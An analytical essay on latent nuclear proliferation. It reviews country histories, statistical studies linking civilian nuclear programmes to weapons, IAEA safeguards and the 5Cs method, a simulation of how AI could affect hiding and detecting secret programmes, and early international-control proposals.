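Taiwan's officials set out to bring the country close to a bomb, and planned to leave the decision to build one until an emergency. They could therefore truthfully say that they had not decided to build a weapon. An outsider who saw only the equipment could have mistaken Taiwan for another state that civilian technology had brought near a bomb. Taiwan is a counterexample to the idea that a state that has not decided to build a bomb must have come close to one by accident.

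### An absence of decisions or a series of partial ones

Civilian work alone did not shorten critical time to a few months in any of the four countries. In each, somebody approved work on weapons before the country had the material for its first bomb.

| Country | Early approval of weapons-related work | Material for a first bomb | Order to build or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Late 1964, under Shastri | About 1969 | September 1972 |
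| France | 1954, under Mendès France | After G1 started up in 1956 | April 1958 |
| Sweden | Defence studies from 1945 | Never separated enough plutonium | None |
| Taiwan | 1960s | Never separated enough plutonium | None |

The phrase "no decision point" can mean that a government never made a decision, that many people each made part of it, that leaders hid it, or that they put it off. India before 1964 comes closest to a government that never decided, if one accepts that Nehru wanted plutonium for energy and national prestige. By the end of that period, India had a plant and a research reactor but little separated plutonium, and American estimates still put it some five years from an explosion. Even this example is doubtful, because Sarkar and The Wire report that Nehru wanted to keep the option open.

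France is the best example of a decision spread among many people. Officials, deputies and several prime ministers each decided part of it, and Gaillard's signature came near the end. The decision was also partly hidden, since Faure publicly denied that France was doing military research. India after Shastri is a similar case, especially if its scientists restarted the design work themselves.

Leaders in both Sweden and Taiwan hedged. Sweden's leaders put off the decision and funded research in the meantime. Taiwan's leaders also put off the final decision, but they had a more definite aim and did more to conceal it.

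The record therefore shows a series of partial decisions. Most concerned something smaller than a bomb, such as a reactor, a study or a "peaceful" device, and the people making them could usually deny that they had chosen a weapon. This supports a modest form of the argument. An outsider waiting for a formal order to build a bomb would have waited until 1958 in France and 1972 in India, when both programmes were well advanced, and indefinitely in Taiwan. But prime ministers and parliaments had earlier chances to refuse. Sweden's government did refuse a design programme in 1958, and France's National Assembly could have voted for the Communist amendment.

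These four cases cannot show that unintended drift never happens. Historians know them well because each country worked on weapons and left evidence of it. A country whose ministers built reactors and fuel plants without considering a bomb would have left no such evidence, and histories of weapons programmes would not include it.

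## How often civilian programmes lead to weapons

Political scientists have tried to study countries that never sought a bomb as well as those that did. They compare countries with more and less civilian nuclear technology to see which started weapons programmes more often and which completed them more often. Their results seem to conflict, largely because researchers define civilian technology differently.

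### Civilian help and sensitive help

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied agreements under which one country helps another with peaceful nuclear work. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and more likely to acquire them. This held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research or power reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no such assistance is "proliferation-proof".

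This result supports the idea that civilian work makes a weapon more likely, but an agreement is an imperfect measure of what a country can do. Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor in the period the data cover. Signing may reflect a government's interest in nuclear technology as much as its ability to develop it.

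Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a companion article on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann found that states used this help to strengthen their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier already has a reason to want a bomb. Unless the statistical analysis fully accounts for the threat from that enemy, part of the threat's effect on weapons programmes will look like an effect of the help.

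Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower kind of help, "sensitive nuclear assistance", in which a state transfers weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or the means to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Using data for 1945 to 2000, he found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were states above a certain level of industrial development. Three of the nine countries that acquired the bomb in that period (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received such assistance. France, for example, built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis observe French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967, less than ten years after the help began.

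Much of the help Kroenig studied was not civilian. A government that accepts a bomb design has usually already decided to build a bomb, so his finding shows that outside help with the hardest steps matters to a state that wants a weapon. It is weak evidence about states that move closer to a weapon without deciding to build one. Kroenig also argues that differences in states' capabilities explain who gets the bomb better than differences in how much they want it. Egypt fits this argument, since it wanted sensitive help in the 1960s and the Soviet Union and China both refused. Japan is a counterexample, because it has long been able to build a bomb and has not done so.

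### Miller's test of power programmes

Miller asked whether countries that produce nuclear electricity, or are building reactors to do so, seek weapons more often than other countries. He identified "pursuit" of a weapon using a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, which counts a country only if it took an important step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology that has no other use.

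Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a nuclear energy programme and never pursued a nuclear weapon. Seventeen countries pursued one after 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Ten of the 17 had an energy programme at some point during the effort, but the energy programme came first in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running when it began pursuing a weapon.

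Miller compared rates using country-years from 1954 to 2000, so one country observed for ten years counts as ten country-years. The numbers of new weapons programmes below are calculated from his percentages.

| Energy programme means | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with one | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (1 start in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
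| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |

On the broader definition, countries with energy programmes started weapons programmes two and a half times as often. But they also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which could make a weapons programme easier with or without power stations. Miller therefore estimated logistic regressions of the form

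ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bE + controls

where p is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in the following year and E is 1 if it has an energy programme. The number e^b, called the odds ratio, gives the factor by which an energy programme multiplies the odds.

He ran nine such models, using three measures of energy programmes and different sets of controls. b was negative in seven of them, and he could not distinguish it from zero at the 95 per cent level in any of the nine. With controls for wealth and industry, the broad definition gave an odds ratio of 1.4, compared with 7.24 for industrial capacity. If a country without an energy programme has a 0.20 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme each year, it has about a 6 per cent chance over thirty years. An odds ratio of 1.4 would raise that to about 8 per cent.

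These findings all rest on about fifteen events. Even a raw difference of two and a half times was not statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a smaller but real effect. Miller acknowledges the problem, but replies that an effect hidden by scarce data should produce large, positive and imprecise estimates, whereas most of his are small and negative. That is a good reason to doubt that power stations make a weapons programme much more likely, but it does not rule out a modest increase.

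Miller also asked whether an energy programme helps a state that is pursuing a weapon to succeed. Four of the nine countries that pursued a weapon with an energy programme succeeded (44 per cent), compared with three of the eight without one (38 per cent). North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium briefly began building it a power reactor in 2002. Counting this as an energy programme changes the success rates to 50 per cent with a programme and about 29 per cent without. This one debatable case therefore widens the gap from about 7 percentage points to about 21, although neither gap is statistically significant.

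Miller's definition also leaves out research reactors, because the policy debate concerns power stations and because many countries with a research reactor never went further. But India made the plutonium for its first device in a research reactor, and Taiwan hoped to use a similar one. Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings can therefore both be true if training and research equipment bring a state closer to a bomb while power stations add little or bring new restraints.

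### Detection and sanctions

Miller's explanation is that an energy programme makes a bomb easier to build but harder to get away with. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch the programme's reactors, purchases and scientists, and inspectors usually have access to its plants.

To test this, he used sixty declassified American assessments of weapons programmes in fifteen countries. Where the country had an energy programme, the assessments underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of cases and overestimated it in 48 per cent. Where there was no energy programme, they underestimated it in 52 per cent and overestimated it in 15 per cent. They were right about a third of the time in both groups, so an energy programme seems to have made American analysts more alarmed without making them much more accurate. The sample may be skewed because the government chooses what to declassify.

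Alarm about an energy programme can lead to pressure on a country pursuing a weapon. The United States had sanctions on such countries in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme and 9 per cent if they did not. A state that wants to avoid attention may therefore do better without power stations. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that Iraq's chances of building a weapon depended critically on obtaining a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. By then Iraq was secretly turning to enrichment instead of the civilian route that analysts expected.

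Sanctions also do more harm to a country that depends on nuclear electricity. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller gives similar accounts of South Korea, Sweden and Japan, but concedes that these are easy cases, since all four were allies or friends of the United States. The threat was weaker elsewhere. The United States never threatened sanctions against France, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority.

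In their argument about latent proliferation, the Wohlstetters expected civilian progress to make a bomb easier to get overall. If Miller is right, power stations reduce the time and money needed but increase the political risk. They could therefore make a bomb easier or harder to get, depending on how much a country needs foreign fuel and how far its suppliers would go to stop it.

### How many latent states built the bomb

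Most countries with nuclear power stations can neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel to separate plutonium, so having power stations is only loosely related to how close a country is to a bomb. A dataset that Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published in 2015 lists every enrichment and reprocessing facility from 1939 to 2012, and counts a country as latent if it had even one, including a small experimental one. By this standard, 31 countries were latent at some time. Miller counts 21 of them that never acquired nuclear weapons, 15 of which had nuclear energy programmes.

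Roughly a third of latent states built the bomb, a far higher share than among countries in general. That share is not the probability that a latent state will build one. A state has to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to make its own bomb material, so all ten states that built the bomb were bound to be on the list, and several of them built their plants for weapons from the start. The list doesn't show how often states that built such plants for civilian reasons went on to build a bomb, which is the figure that matters for latent proliferation.

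Whitlark and Mehta examine the histories of 32 latent states. Ten had nuclear weapons at some point, and another 17 had a weapons programme. Only five, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain, had purely energy-related programmes, and none of them has built a bomb. In a statistical analysis, Whitlark and Mehta also find that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards latency, while energy needs generally do not.

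Most states that reached latency had an interest in weapons at some time, which at face value counts against the idea of innocent drift. But the 17 are a mixed group. Japan is not among the five, so it must be one of the 17, presumably because its military had a nuclear weapons programme during the Second World War. That programme ended more than ten years before Japan began building power reactors, so it is poor evidence about why Japan later built fuel plants.

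The dataset also treats laboratories and industrial plants alike. Iraq and Libya both count as latent, though neither mastered the technology well enough to build a bomb.

### The "danger zone"

Herzog (2020), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"*, tried instead to measure how developed a country's nuclear technology is. He proposes that the risk is highest at intermediate levels, because a country with little nuclear technology cannot build a bomb and one with a great deal has already passed up many chances to do so.

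His Nuclear Fuel Cycle Index scores eight parts of a civilian programme out of ten:

Index = (2E + 2R + M + C + F + H + Q + P)/10

Enrichment (E) and reprocessing (R) count double. The other technologies are uranium mining and milling (M), conversion (C), fuel fabrication (F), heavy water production (H), research reactors (Q) and power reactors (P). For each technology except the reactors, a laboratory earns 2 points, a pilot plant 5 and a commercial plant 8, plus up to 2 for years of operation. The reactor scores depend on how many reactors a country has and how long they have run. The index ranges from 0 to 10.

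Herzog calculated it for 14 countries at important moments since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

| Country and year | Score | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | 0.8 | Israel bombed its suspected reactor |
| Libya, 2003 | 2.4 | Gave up its weapons programme |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3.4 | War ended its weapons programme |
| South Africa, 1982 | 4.4 | Had two devices and could have tested |
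| North Korea, 2006 | 5.5 | First test |
| Israel, 1979 | 5.7 | Suspected test |
| India, 1974 | 6.5 | First test |
| Pakistan, 1990 | 6.5 | The US president stopped certifying that it had no bomb |
| Brazil, 1998 | 6.6 | Joined the treaty |
| Argentina, 1995 | 7.2 | Joined the treaty |

The danger zone runs from 4.4 to 6.5, the lowest and highest scores of the five countries that built weapons, each taken in the year Herzog uses to mark when the country became able to test one. India and Pakistan scored higher, at 9.4 and 7.8, when they tested in 1998, but both could already build a bomb by then. Brazil falls outside the zone by a tenth of a point. Herzog calls the analysis preliminary, and the risk curve he draws through the points is theoretical. To estimate the risk, one would need to know how many countries spent time in the zone and left it unarmed, as Brazil, Argentina and Japan presumably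 did.

A country may also have a middling score because it wants a bomb. A government that needs only enough material for a few weapons does not need commercial plants, so it builds small ones and scores lower than a country with a real nuclear industry. Two pilot plants, one for enrichment and one for reprocessing, would add only 2.8 points after ten years of operation, even if the country could make bombs with them. Herzog accepts that a weapons state could in theory score low, and says that being in the zone can sometimes signal intent, since a half-developed fuel cycle makes little sense for producing electricity.

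Herzog suggests that other governments might help Iran through the zone, under strict inspection, to the higher levels at which countries have historically held back. He makes a similar point about South Korea, arguing that larger plants would make it more dependent on foreign nuclear trade. But if countries at the top of the scale hold back because they never much wanted a bomb, or because they have a protector, giving another country similar plants will not give it the same reasons for restraint, and it would shorten that country's breakout time. Herzog himself says the risk at the top is low only if the norm against proliferation is strong and the state's security does not change dramatically, for example through the loss of a nuclear-armed ally.

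Even so, one unexplained pilot plant can be more worrying than a large industry, so the index casts doubt on the assumption that each step closer to a weapon adds to the danger.

### Which cases count

Because there are so few weapons programmes to study, disagreements about individual countries matter a good deal. Way's list includes Argentina, the only country in Miller's data that had a power reactor running before it pursued a weapon. Hymans (2012), in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, removes Argentina from a similar list because his research found that it never had a weapons project. He adds Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered a weapons project in 1974, though Miller counts it among the countries that never pursued a weapon. If Hymans is right about both, no country has started pursuing a weapon when it already had a power reactor running.

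Iran is another doubtful case. It began building a power reactor in 1975, but the war with Iraq had halted work by the time the weapons programme started. Without Iran, the link between energy and weapons programmes in Miller's data, before any controls, weakens and is no longer close to statistical significance. He reran his analysis with two other scholars' lists of weapons programmes and again found no significant effect once he controlled for wealth and industry. This strengthens the result, but all these lists draw on much the same incomplete historical record.

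### A low rate that policy may have produced

Even a reliable finding of no effect would not show that civilian technology is harmless. Miller attributes the weak link largely to governments that feared a strong one and so inspected plants, blocked exports and threatened to cut off fuel. He calls the old prediction at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". On this account, the controls have kept the rate low, and it could rise if they lapsed. Only four of the sixty reactors under construction in 2017 were export sales by American firms, so the United States had already lost much of its power to threaten a cut-off.

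Herzog cites a count by other scholars in which 24 of the 58 states that could afford nuclear weapons activities (41 per cent) engaged in them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, compared with 13 of 83 (16 per cent) afterwards. The treaty may explain some of the decline, but alliances, export controls and the cost of the weapon changed over the same decades, and comparing the two periods cannot separate their effects.

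The data could also hide a real danger from nuclear power programmes if suppliers had refused power reactors to the countries most likely to want a bomb. Miller looked for such refusals and found only one that succeeded, against Libya, which already had a weapons programme. Countries may also choose nuclear power partly because they do not expect to need weapons, which would hide the danger in the same way. Miller controlled for rivalries, recent conflicts and nuclear-armed allies, but says he cannot rule this out.

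### Technological momentum and the people in charge

The boldest version of the argument from capability is technological momentum, the idea that having the means to build a weapon creates the demand for one. Kroenig quotes the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, who summarise the view as saying that once a country has a latent capacity, it is "only a matter of time" before others expect it to build the bomb. The 21 latent states that never built one, some of which have had the capacity for decades, are strong evidence against this view.

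A civilian programme more plausibly leads to weapons through the people who run it. An atomic energy agency may lobby for a bomb to increase its budget or prestige, as Sagan has argued. But such an agency can also lobby against one. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering a weapon because of how it would affect their reprocessing plans. Whether a civilian programme creates supporters or opponents of the bomb depends on what its managers stand to lose.

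Hymans also challenges the momentum argument. On his list of 17 weapons projects, all seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. Most of the countries in the later group had run a research reactor for years before they started. Analysts, by contrast, have long said that the bomb is getting easier to build, and two veterans of the American programme wrote in 2009 that a well-industrialised country could build one in under three years.

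He thinks the main reason is management. Building a bomb takes many motivated, careful scientists and engineers, and leaders get the best from them by respecting their professional standards. In countries with weak institutions, leaders interfere instead and unintentionally wreck their own projects.

The slowdown may have had other causes. Later projects usually had to hide, and military attacks stopped those of Iraq and Syria. Hymans considers the treaty, alliances and military threats, and finds each useful but not enough to explain the pattern. His evidence concerns what happens after a government has decided to build a bomb. It is a strong reason to distrust short estimates of critical time, but it doesn't establish whether leaders are more likely to choose a bomb when they believe one is near, and that belief can tempt them even if the estimate behind it is wrong by years.

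The Wohlstetters were most worried about countries that already had separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium and needed little more to build a weapon. There is very little historical evidence about such countries. According to Hymans, India was the only one of the 17 with ready access to such material when its project began, and even India did not yet have enough for a device. Japan, which is under American protection, has had enough for decades and has not built one.

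## Monitoring capability when intentions are unknown

Very few states have begun a weapons project with bomb material already at hand, so nobody can calculate how likely a state with such material is to build a bomb. Other governments can instead monitor what the state is able to do, whatever it says it wants. The usual argument is that a government's intentions may be secret, may change or may not exist yet, whereas inspectors can measure its plants and nuclear material. If the state could build a bomb faster than other governments could find out and stop it, they would be too late if they waited for proof that it had decided to build one. They should therefore monitor its capability before they suspect it of anything.

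The timing can be put as an inequality. Let T be the state's critical time, d the time others need to discover a decision to build, and r the time they need to respond effectively. They can afford to wait for evidence of a decision only if

d + r < T

Suppose discovery takes six months and an effective response takes a year. Waiting is safe if critical time is five years, but it stops being safe once civilian projects have cut that to one year, even though the state's leaders have decided nothing.

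### Hidden, changeable and unformed intentions

A spy can uncover a secret decision, as the CIA's source in Taiwan's nuclear institute showed, but only if the government has made one. Levite and Dalton add that even good access to leaders can mislead. Nuclear work often starts before any formal decision, and leaders may keep a decision tacit to avoid an early backlash. They may also deceive their own colleagues in formal meetings, partly because they suspect that foreigners are listening.

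Still, intentions are rarely as hard to detect as the argument assumes. In France, India, Sweden and Taiwan, someone approved work on the device itself before the country had material for a bomb, and such approvals leave evidence in the form of budgets, staff and laboratories. The argument is stronger for a state like Japan, which has the material but no known weapons work, and for later changes of mind, which today's evidence cannot rule out.

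### What observers can see

Capability is easy to observe at plants a state has declared and much harder to observe elsewhere. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that weaponisation can take place in small or dispersed laboratories, which is why monitoring has concentrated on fissile material. But Levite and Dalton think a state can now build centrifuge plants, which can produce that material, far more secretly than people once imagined.

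Henry Sokolski, who co-edited the Wohlstetters' papers, is more pessimistic. He points out in *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation and Prevention* (2010) that the IAEA failed to detect secret programmes in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. A hidden plant could make T shorter than outsiders think.

### When a warning comes too late

Monitoring reduces the detection delay, d, but not the response time, r. If a state needs three weeks to build a bomb and others need a year to stop it, they would be too late even if they learned of the decision within the hour. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest while the critical time is still long and others can respond to the trend. Once the critical time is very short, they would have to lengthen it, for example by limiting plants and stocks, or agree in advance on a faster response.

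Sokolski argues that a true safeguard must detect a diversion early enough for outside powers to stop the state from building a bomb, and that "anything less is only monitoring". He believes a state could turn some declared material into bombs within hours or days, too quickly for any inspection system to give timely warning.

But r depends on politics as well as logistics. According to Levite and Dalton, governments tend to put off acting because they hope more information will settle the matter or want to avoid failing while in office. The United States debated whether to stop China's programme in the 1950s and 1960s, and later North Korea's, without reaching a conclusion. If a government hesitates like this, an earlier warning may only lengthen the delay.

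### Whether any evidence could refute the argument

A critic can object that no evidence could count against the idea of latent proliferation. One can say that a state that built a bomb was getting closer all along, and that any other state just hasn't decided yet. Clean inspections, sincere officials and an archive with no papers on weapons are all compatible with a state moving closer to a bomb without deciding to, so a government could behave well for fifty years and remain under suspicion.

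This is a good objection to treating the absence of a decision as a sign of danger. Evidence changes the odds that a state will build a bomb as follows:

new odds = old odds × Pr(evidence if it will build one) / Pr(evidence if it will not)

Suppose that states that will build a bomb in twenty years and states that never will both show no sign of a decision today. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the absence of a sign does not change the odds that a state will build a bomb.

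However, the case for monitoring a state rests on estimates of d, r and T, not on a prediction that the state will build a bomb. Those estimates can be wrong. If a state used up its separated plutonium as fuel and closed its enrichment plant, its critical time would rise and the case for watching it closely would weaken. People insure their houses without predicting a fire, and forty years without one do not show that the insurance was a mistake, but how much they should pay depends on how often houses burn. Similarly, the fact that 21 latent states never built a bomb does not refute the case for inspection, but it is a reason to prefer cheap, routine monitoring to measures that treat every such state as a suspect.

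### Counting the material

IAEA safeguards put the argument into practice by measuring nuclear material whatever its owner intends. For each part of a plant, inspectors check the operator's figures for

unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Most reactors are easy to check because their fuel assemblies are separate objects that inspectors can count and identify. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are harder to check because they handle material as gas, liquid or powder. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, some of this material stays in pipes and filters, where operators mostly have to estimate it with models that are less certain than ordinary measurements. The difference between the amount recorded and the amount found is therefore seldom exactly zero, even when no material has been diverted.

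A plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and could account for it to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, so the operator could not simply take that amount. Sokolski says that inspectors lose track of many bombs' worth of material every year at declared fuel-making plants. Much of this may be measurement error, but accounting alone cannot always distinguish error from theft, and it is least precise at the plants that bring a state closest to a bomb.

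### Timeliness goals

How soon inspectors should notice a diversion depends on how quickly the state could make a weapon from the material. The IAEA calls material "direct use" if a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without further enrichment or irradiation. This includes highly enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium. Low-enriched and natural uranium are "indirect use". The agency's standard goals are to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for direct-use material that is fresh or already separated, three months for direct-use material in spent fuel, and one year for indirect-use material.

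NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA glossary for the underlying rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into weapon components. (NPEC is Sokolski's research group in Washington.) The IAEA puts conversion at one to three weeks for separated plutonium compounds, so a state could finish the components before the month ended. Even if inspectors met the goal exactly, other governments would have no time left to respond.

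The rule also assumes a worst case in which the state has working conversion facilities and has already built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. If the state has done none of this, the work on the device could take months or years, and a warning after one month would leave plenty of time to respond. Whether the goals are adequate therefore depends largely on how far the state's weapons research has gone, which the IAEA does not routinely check.

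The agency may also accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Japan has had that finding since 2004. This is a sensible way to save effort, because a state with no hidden conversion plant could not use diverted material as quickly. But a state that does not deserve this trust may get further before anyone notices.

### The Additional Protocol

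Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on what states had declared and largely missed Iraq's secret programme. That failure and doubts about North Korea's declarations led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that adopt it.

The protocol covers what simple accounting would miss. A state must report exports of certain goods that contain no nuclear material but help to produce it, such as large quantities of very pure graphite or heavy water for reactors. It must also report research on enrichment, reprocessing and other parts of the fuel cycle, even if the work uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work.

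Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the changes since 1991 have made safeguards much more effective. Sokolski thinks that no proposed inspection system, including the protocol, adequately solves the problem of hidden plants and missing material. His main examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because none of the four states had a protocol in force when its secret work came to light. They show how the older system failed, but also that a state with something to hide can decline to sign the protocol.

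The protocol does not cover weapons research as such. It defines reportable research as work on conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, reprocessing and some waste treatment, excluding basic science. A physicist who studied how metal behaves under explosive pressure, as India's scientists did in the late 1960s, would not be doing fuel-cycle research.

### Certifying a lawful approach

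Levite and Dalton argue that a state could exploit the IAEA's narrow mandate, which covers nuclear material but not warheads or missiles, by declaring everything as it approaches the threshold. Inspectors would confirm that none of the declared uranium is missing and that its enrichment is as stated. Each report would document the state's progress and support its claim that the progress was legal.

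In such a case the agency can do little except report its findings to its board and complain if the state obstructs it. Its reports can still do more than certify compliance. In a statement on Iran, the IAEA said that it could not ignore a stock of over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, and could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful while safeguards questions remained open. In November 2025, after the attacks on Iran's plants, the IAEA (2025) was still asking for inspections there to resume in full. The agency's head can also explain the findings in public, as Rafael Grossi has often done. Other governments then have an accurate account of the material, but they must judge for themselves what it is for.

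Levite and Dalton suggest giving the UN Security Council a standing body to investigate suspected weapons work, like the commissions that once inspected Iraq. The body would use a technical map of the path to a weapon, covering warheads, delivery and military preparation. It could find the approvals and laboratories that material accounting misses. But permanent members could presumably veto investigations of friendly states. Levite and Dalton themselves find it almost inconceivable that non-nuclear states would accept new demands while nuclear disarmament is deadlocked.

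### The 5Cs

A cheaper improvement would be to interpret existing information better. Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, observed that a nuclear weapons programme has no clear, internationally accepted definition, which makes disputes harder to settle. Their project looked for combinations of materials, equipment, activities and context that could distinguish peaceful work from weapons work. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) hoped this would give earlier warning and show states how to reassure others.

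Levite and Dalton develop the idea into the "5Cs". Two are the IAEA's existing tests, correctness and completeness, and the other three concern whether a programme makes sense as a civilian one. Analysts using the method presume that peaceful nuclear work is legitimate and look for activities that need more explanation.

A hypothetical state has one large power reactor, which runs on imported fuel, and a small enrichment plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year. It also has 130 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which it says is for a future research reactor.

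| Test | What it asks | The invented state |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the declared figures true? | Yes: inspectors' measurements match |
| Completeness | Has the state declared everything? | Apparently: samples and visits reveal nothing else |
| Compatibility | Do the scale, order and purpose of the work fit the stated aim? | Poorly: the research reactor has no site or budget |
| Cohesion | Do separate activities fit together as a known path to a weapon? | Possibly: one laboratory makes uranium metal, and an army institute studies implosions |
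| Consistency | Does the programme have the usual features of civilian nuclear work? | No: the enrichment plant has no safety licence, accident insurance or waste plan |

The enrichment plant makes little sense as an energy project because it would need about 29 years to produce one year's fuel for a large power reactor, which takes roughly 144,000 units of separative work. The same plant could turn the 130 kg into a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium in about a month.

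In a different context, the plant is a licensed pilot for a commercial one with investors and customers, the research reactor is half built, the metal laboratory publishes its work on reactor fuel, and the army institute does no implosion research. The state now passes all five tests, but it still has the same uranium and could still produce the material for a bomb in a month. The 5Cs help observers judge what a programme is for, but observers need a separate estimate of how close it has come to a bomb.

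The method also gives the state a chance to prove its critics wrong, which partly answers the charge that no evidence could count in its favour. But it has no agreed weights or pass mark, so two analysts could apply it in good faith and disagree. A patient state that is hedging could do well by obtaining the licences and publishing the papers, while an innocent but poorly planned programme could fail, since governments have often built nuclear plants for prestige or on poor economic forecasts. Japan would do well on consistency but less well on compatibility, because it has separated far more plutonium than its reactors have used.

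### A model of hiding and finding

All these methods work only if observers can see enough. Allison and Herzog built a simulation to explore whether new technology, especially AI, could make secret weapons programmes harder to detect. They suggest that AI might replace some of the experts a programme needs and that 3D printing might reduce its dependence on conspicuous factories. AI could also help analysts search satellite images and trade records. But governments have usually improved detection in bursts after a crisis, as they did after Iraq, whereas AI advances continuously because of commercial demand.

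The model has one index for the ability to hide, which starts at 20 in 2025, and another for the ability to detect, which starts at 50. The hiding index after t years is

H = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where g is its growth rate. Detection rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Under a crash programme it instead rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. If G is the hiding index minus the detection index, the chance of detecting a secret attempt is

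0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(kG))

where k is 0.4, or 0.6 with the crash programme. With k at 0.4, detection is about 98 per cent likely when detectors lead by 10 points, 55 per cent when the two are level and 12 per cent when hiders lead by 10.

Allison and Herzog assume an average of one secret attempt in the world every twenty years, roughly the rate they would expect if each of ten capable states had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one each year. In a second version, the rate rises as hiding gets easier, up to four times that level. The table shows the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

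| AI scenario and assumed doubling time for hiding | Usual upgrades | Crash programme | Usual upgrades, rising attempts | Crash programme, rising attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive, 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative, 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. The percentages depend heavily on numbers they chose for plausibility. In the transformative scenario, the hiding index approaches 120 while the crash programme raises detection only to 82, so even improved detection must eventually fail. With a constant rate of attempts, the formula's result could not exceed 36 per cent. The rise to 76 per cent comes from the added assumption that states will make more attempts.

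The doubling times also come from other technologies, such as computer chips and successive AI models. Nobody has shown that a model twice as capable makes a weapons programme twice as easy to hide. Allison and Herzog cite a more sceptical view that states may struggle to absorb new technology, which would fit Hymans's account of badly managed projects.

They also claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. But by their own formula, the share that escapes detection would fall from 90 to 85 per cent at most, a reduction of about 6 per cent.

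Some of Allison and Herzog's conclusions depend less on the exact figures. They find that when hiding improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does. The expected number of undetected attempts is proportional to the total number of attempts, so halving the baseline rate of attempts would halve the expected number that go undetected in every scenario, however fast AI improved. They therefore recommend reducing states' reasons to want a bomb, for example through security assurances, as well as investing in detection.

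## Limits on enrichment, reprocessing and supply

A state could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within weeks, so inspectors may report a diversion promptly and still be too late. Some writers conclude that governments should restrict the most dangerous civilian work as well as monitor it. These restrictions are meant to keep the critical time, the time a state needs to make a bomb, longer than other governments need to discover its decision and respond. Proposals range from banning certain plants to ending nuclear power.

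### International ownership in 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Robert Oppenheimer helped write for the US State Department, proposed that an international authority own every dangerous nuclear activity, meaning any that a government could quickly turn to making explosives. National governments would run only the safe ones. Albert Wohlstetter discussed this plan in a 1976 essay reprinted in Sokolski (2010), *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. The report's planners thought it unworkable to let governments own dangerous plants and rely on inspectors to catch misuse. Under international ownership, a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to work out what the government intended.

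The plan depended partly on the belief that reactor operators could spoil plutonium for weapons by leaving the fuel in longer, which would give the world two or three years' warning. Within weeks, a committee of scientists from the wartime bomb project conceded that such plutonium might still work in a weapon, though much less well. American weapon designers later found that even this assessment was too optimistic. The 1946 report had warned that the boundary between safe and dangerous work would move as technology changed.

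The United States put a version of the proposal to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan. It would have let the Americans keep their bombs until international control was working, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Wohlstetter observed that the world then came to rely on accounting and inspection, which the planners had dismissed.

### Wohlstetter's ban on accumulating bomb material

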